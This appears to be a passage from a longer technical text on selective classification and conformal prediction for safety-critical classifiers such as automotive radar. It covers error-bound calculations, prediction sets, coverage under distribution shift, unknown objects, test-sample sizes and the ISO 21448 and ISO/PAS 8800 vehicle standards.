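A selective classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise rejects the case. The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate observed at each threshold, but the true rate may be higher, because a few hundred held-out examples can contain fewer errors than usual by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use an upper limit instead of the observed rate. If the classifier accepts n held-out examples and gets j of them wrong, the limit b solves

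Σ_{i=0..j} C(n, i) · bⁱ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from n. The left side is the chance of seeing j errors or fewer if the true error rate were b, and δ is the risk of a broken promise that the engineer will tolerate. The table gives the limit for 1,000 accepted examples and δ = 5%.

| Errors observed | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
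| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

To promise 1%, the engineer can therefore afford only four errors in 1,000.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the most favourable one would make its error limit more likely to be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the examples by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds. If the limit at the current threshold is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 steps. Each step's limit is allowed a failure probability of δ/13, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ.

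They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They set δ to 0.1%, chose the thresholds on about 5,000 images, and checked them on about 5,000 others.

| Promised error limit | Cases answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

Reducing the error rate from 6.5% to about 1% required rejecting a fifth of the images. A real guarantee would probably have required rejecting more, because the published limits look tighter than the formula allows. At the 1% setting, about 31 of the 3,900 accepted images were wrong, which gives an error limit of about 1.5% at the stated δ.

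Ambiguous data can force a classifier to reject many more cases to meet an error limit. Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) give a simple model in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* that fits a radar case. Suppose echoes are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, and an echo at position x comes from a pedestrian with probability x and from a stop sign otherwise. The best possible classifier is wrong 25% of the time. If it answers only within a distance s of either end, it answers a share 2s of the cases and gets a share s/2 of those answers wrong. An error rate of 1% then requires s = 0.02, so even with perfect probabilities the classifier must reject 96% of the echoes.

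Some papers limit the errors as a share of all cases, including rejected ones, which is easier to meet. In the same model, a 1% limit of this kind lets the classifier answer 20% of the echoes, and 5% of its answers are wrong. Neither kind of limit protects a rare class. If pedestrians make up 1% of the answered objects, a classifier that calls every pedestrian a car can still meet a 1% limit. Gangrade and colleagues note that some researchers set a separate limit for each class.

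A threshold also helps only to the extent that more confident predictions are more likely to be correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, 15% of even the most confident ones were wrong, so the classifier could meet a 10% error limit only by rejecting every prediction.

### Returning a set of classes

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, returns a set of classes instead of rejecting. The original version retrains the model for every candidate class. Split conformal prediction trains it once, and Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the usual steps for a classifier:

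1. Hold out n labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Give each one the score 1 − p_true, where p_true is the probability that the network assigned to the true class. A high score means a poor fit.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here α is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new input, return every class whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off.

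With 999 examples and an error limit of 5%, the position is 1,000 × 0.95, so the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.90, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.10. The three-class network that gave a car 0.87, a bicycle 0.12 and a stop sign 0.02 would return "car or bicycle".

The proof uses the fact that, if the new object comes from the same source as the 999 examples, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked together. That score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, however bad the network is. Doubling all the logits would reduce the bicycle's probability to 0.02, but it would also push the scores of the network's held-out errors towards 1 and raise the cut-off.

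Poor probabilities make the sets larger instead. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that scores based on the true class probabilities give the smallest sets on average, so a better-calibrated network may still be useful. Sets also grow when the network is often wrong. Patel's radar networks were wrong nearly one time in five even in the familiar scene, so for 95% coverage, the sets for many echoes would have to include two or more classes.

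A person can use a conformal set directly. In a randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues, some participants saw the network's top three classes each time, and others saw conformal sets with the same overall coverage. The second group was more accurate in all three tasks. In one task, naming objects photographed from awkward angles, the sets contained an average of 1.68 of the 20 classes and included the true class 94.1% of the time, against a target of 93.5%.

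A car has to turn the set of possible classes into one action. It could choose one that is acceptable for every class in the set, such as slowing down for "pedestrian or stop sign". *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this policy for a base station that picks a radio beam to suit every plausible location of the receiver.

### An average over all cases

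The 95% coverage is an average over all kinds of objects and over every collection of 999 examples the engineer might have gathered. For any one collection, the true coverage will typically lie between 93.6% and 96.4%. Coverage can differ much more between kinds of objects. If 80% of objects are near and their prediction sets contain the true class 99% of the time, the average is still 95% when the prediction sets for distant objects contain it only 79% of the time.

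*ConformalHDC* (2026) distinguishes this average, called marginal coverage, from coverage for each class and coverage for each possible input. Ideally, a braking system would have coverage for each possible input, but Tibshirani and colleagues explain that no method can provide this for every distribution of data without returning sets too large to be useful.

Setting a separate cut-off for each class can provide coverage for each class. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* uses guarantees of this kind for objects in camera images. Because a radar measures distance, an engineer could also set a separate cut-off for each distance band. Each cut-off needs its own examples, at least 19 for a 5% limit and at least 9,999 for a limit of one in 10,000. With fewer, the calculated position of the cut-off lies beyond the end of the list.

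The same ranking argument can set a braking threshold. An engineer could take 99 independent recordings of pedestrians and have the car brake whenever the pedestrian probability reaches the lowest value among them. A new pedestrian is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it ranks lowest and is missed is 1%. The threshold may be so low that the car brakes for nearly everything.

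The error rate can exceed the 5% limit when a system acts only on sets with a single class. If 700 of 1,000 sets contain one class, all 50 permitted misses could be among them, which is an error rate of 7.1%. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) defines a "safety region" of inputs whose set contains only the label "safe". The method limits the probability that an input is both in this region and unsafe. If the limit is 5% and the region holds 20% of all inputs, up to a quarter of the inputs in it could be unsafe.

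### When the scene changes

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and test examples does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but hand-picked examples do not, as Cresswell and colleagues point out about an earlier experiment. Calibration and test recordings from different streets also fail to meet it.

Patel's two scenes show how large the failure can be. With these networks, the simplest prediction set, which contains only the top class, would satisfy an error limit of 20% in the first scene but miss the true class about 40% of the time in the second. A conformal set could compensate by including more classes, but only if the network's confidence fell, and it barely fell in these networks.

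Bhattacharjee and Jung (2024) added noise to satellite photographs of ten types of land to test whether larger sets can signal that conditions have changed (*Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction*). The table gives the average number of classes per set at a 10% error limit.

| Network | Clean images | Strongest Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.08 | 6.39 |
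| MobileNetV2 | 0.98 | 1.74 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Some average set sizes are below 1 because some sets are empty. The warning worked for ResNet50, whose outputs became less certain as the noise increased. InceptionV3 stayed confident, so its sets gave no warning. Bhattacharjee and Jung conclude that engineers who want this warning should prefer an uncertain network to an overconfident one. They did not report how often the sets still contained the true class. On corrupted spectra, Patel's networks behaved more like InceptionV3.

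Researchers have extended conformal prediction to some kinds of shift. In 2019, Tibshirani, Barber and two colleagues published a weighted version that handles covariate shift by reweighting the calibration examples, under the same conditions as the reweighting described earlier for post-hoc corrections. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calibrates on deliberately altered inputs, which kept coverage within a chosen tolerance across a range of attack strengths. That result is for attacks of a known type, so it does not cover the shift caused by moving to a new street.

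Adaptive conformal prediction raises or lowers the error setting during use as true outcomes arrive. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) argues that this needs a long warm-up before the guarantee holds. In a car, the true class of an object is also seldom available. The car might label a distant echo after driving closer, but that label would come from the same classifier or from a camera that can also be wrong.

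### Objects that are not on the list

A prediction set cannot contain the true class of a sandbag if the classifier has no "sandbag" class. If 2% of objects on the road belong to untrained classes and the guarantee holds for the rest, average coverage falls only from 95% to 93.1%, even though every set for an untrained object is wrong.

An empty set means that no class fits well enough, so it can flag some unknown objects, but it misses those that the classifier labels confidently. A sandbag that receives a confidence of 0.95 for "bicycle" produces the set "bicycle", just as a bicycle would. An engineer can instead apply the cut-off rule to a familiarity score, such as the distance to the nearest class centre. With 999 calibration objects from known classes, flagging everything beyond the 950th smallest distance limits false alarms to 5% on average. This does not guarantee that any minimum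 share of unknown objects will be caught, because the calibration data contain none.

Few published studies apply conformal prediction to radar. *Inductive Conformal Prediction Enhanced LSTM-SNN Network* (2024) used it to distinguish birds from drones in airport radar data, with confidence levels such as 98%. For SAR images, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, built prediction sets from calibrated confidences when little measured data was available. They included problems with unknown targets, where a prediction set needs some way to represent "none of these" in order to include the true target. There seems to be no published conformal test on automotive radar spectra, although the recordings from Patel's two scenes would suit one.

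### How many trials a claim needs

Engineers can also test the finished system instead of guaranteeing a limit in advance. If its true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula with j = 0. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, engineers therefore need about 30,000 trials without an error. One error raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and three raise it to about 78,000.

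The system's error rate also has to be much lower than the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If it averages one error in 20,000 trials, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without an error. If it averages one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

By this rule, the 99 pedestrians in the braking example support a miss rate of 3%, not 1%. Both numbers are correct, but the 1% is an average over all the groups of 99 pedestrians the engineer might have recorded, while the 3% holds for 95% of those groups.

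Counting each radar frame as a trial greatly understates how much data is needed to guarantee a limit on errors. Patel's second scene supplied more than 30,000 spectra, but they came from only seven objects. Seven independent trials without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of 35%. It is better to count encounters, where an encounter is one object met once in one setting, and to spread them over many streets. A claim about pedestrians needs 30,000 encounters with pedestrians, which takes 1.5 million objects if one in 50 is a pedestrian.

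A limit on failures per hour is even harder to demonstrate. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), a study of robots that work beside people, uses a target of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three million hours without such a failure, or about four months with 1,000 machines running day and night. The testing would have to start again after any change to the network, including retraining on the test cases it got wrong.

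### What the vehicle standards require

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a radar works as designed but its classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a stop sign. Manufacturers have to identify such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. The standard classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Manufacturers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They choose and justify the acceptance criteria themselves, so the standard sets no general limit on a classifier's error rate.

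ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to vehicle systems that contain artificial intelligence. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by a trained model's inadequate outputs, as well as by design errors and random hardware faults. It also extends the safety work to the training and test data.

A conformal set or a guaranteed threshold can support the safety case for known scenarios if the calibration data represent them. The calibration data provide no guarantee for unknown scenarios. For example, 30,000 correct answers about bicycles put no limit on the error rate for sandbags. ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles after release, when objects missing from the calibration data may first appear.
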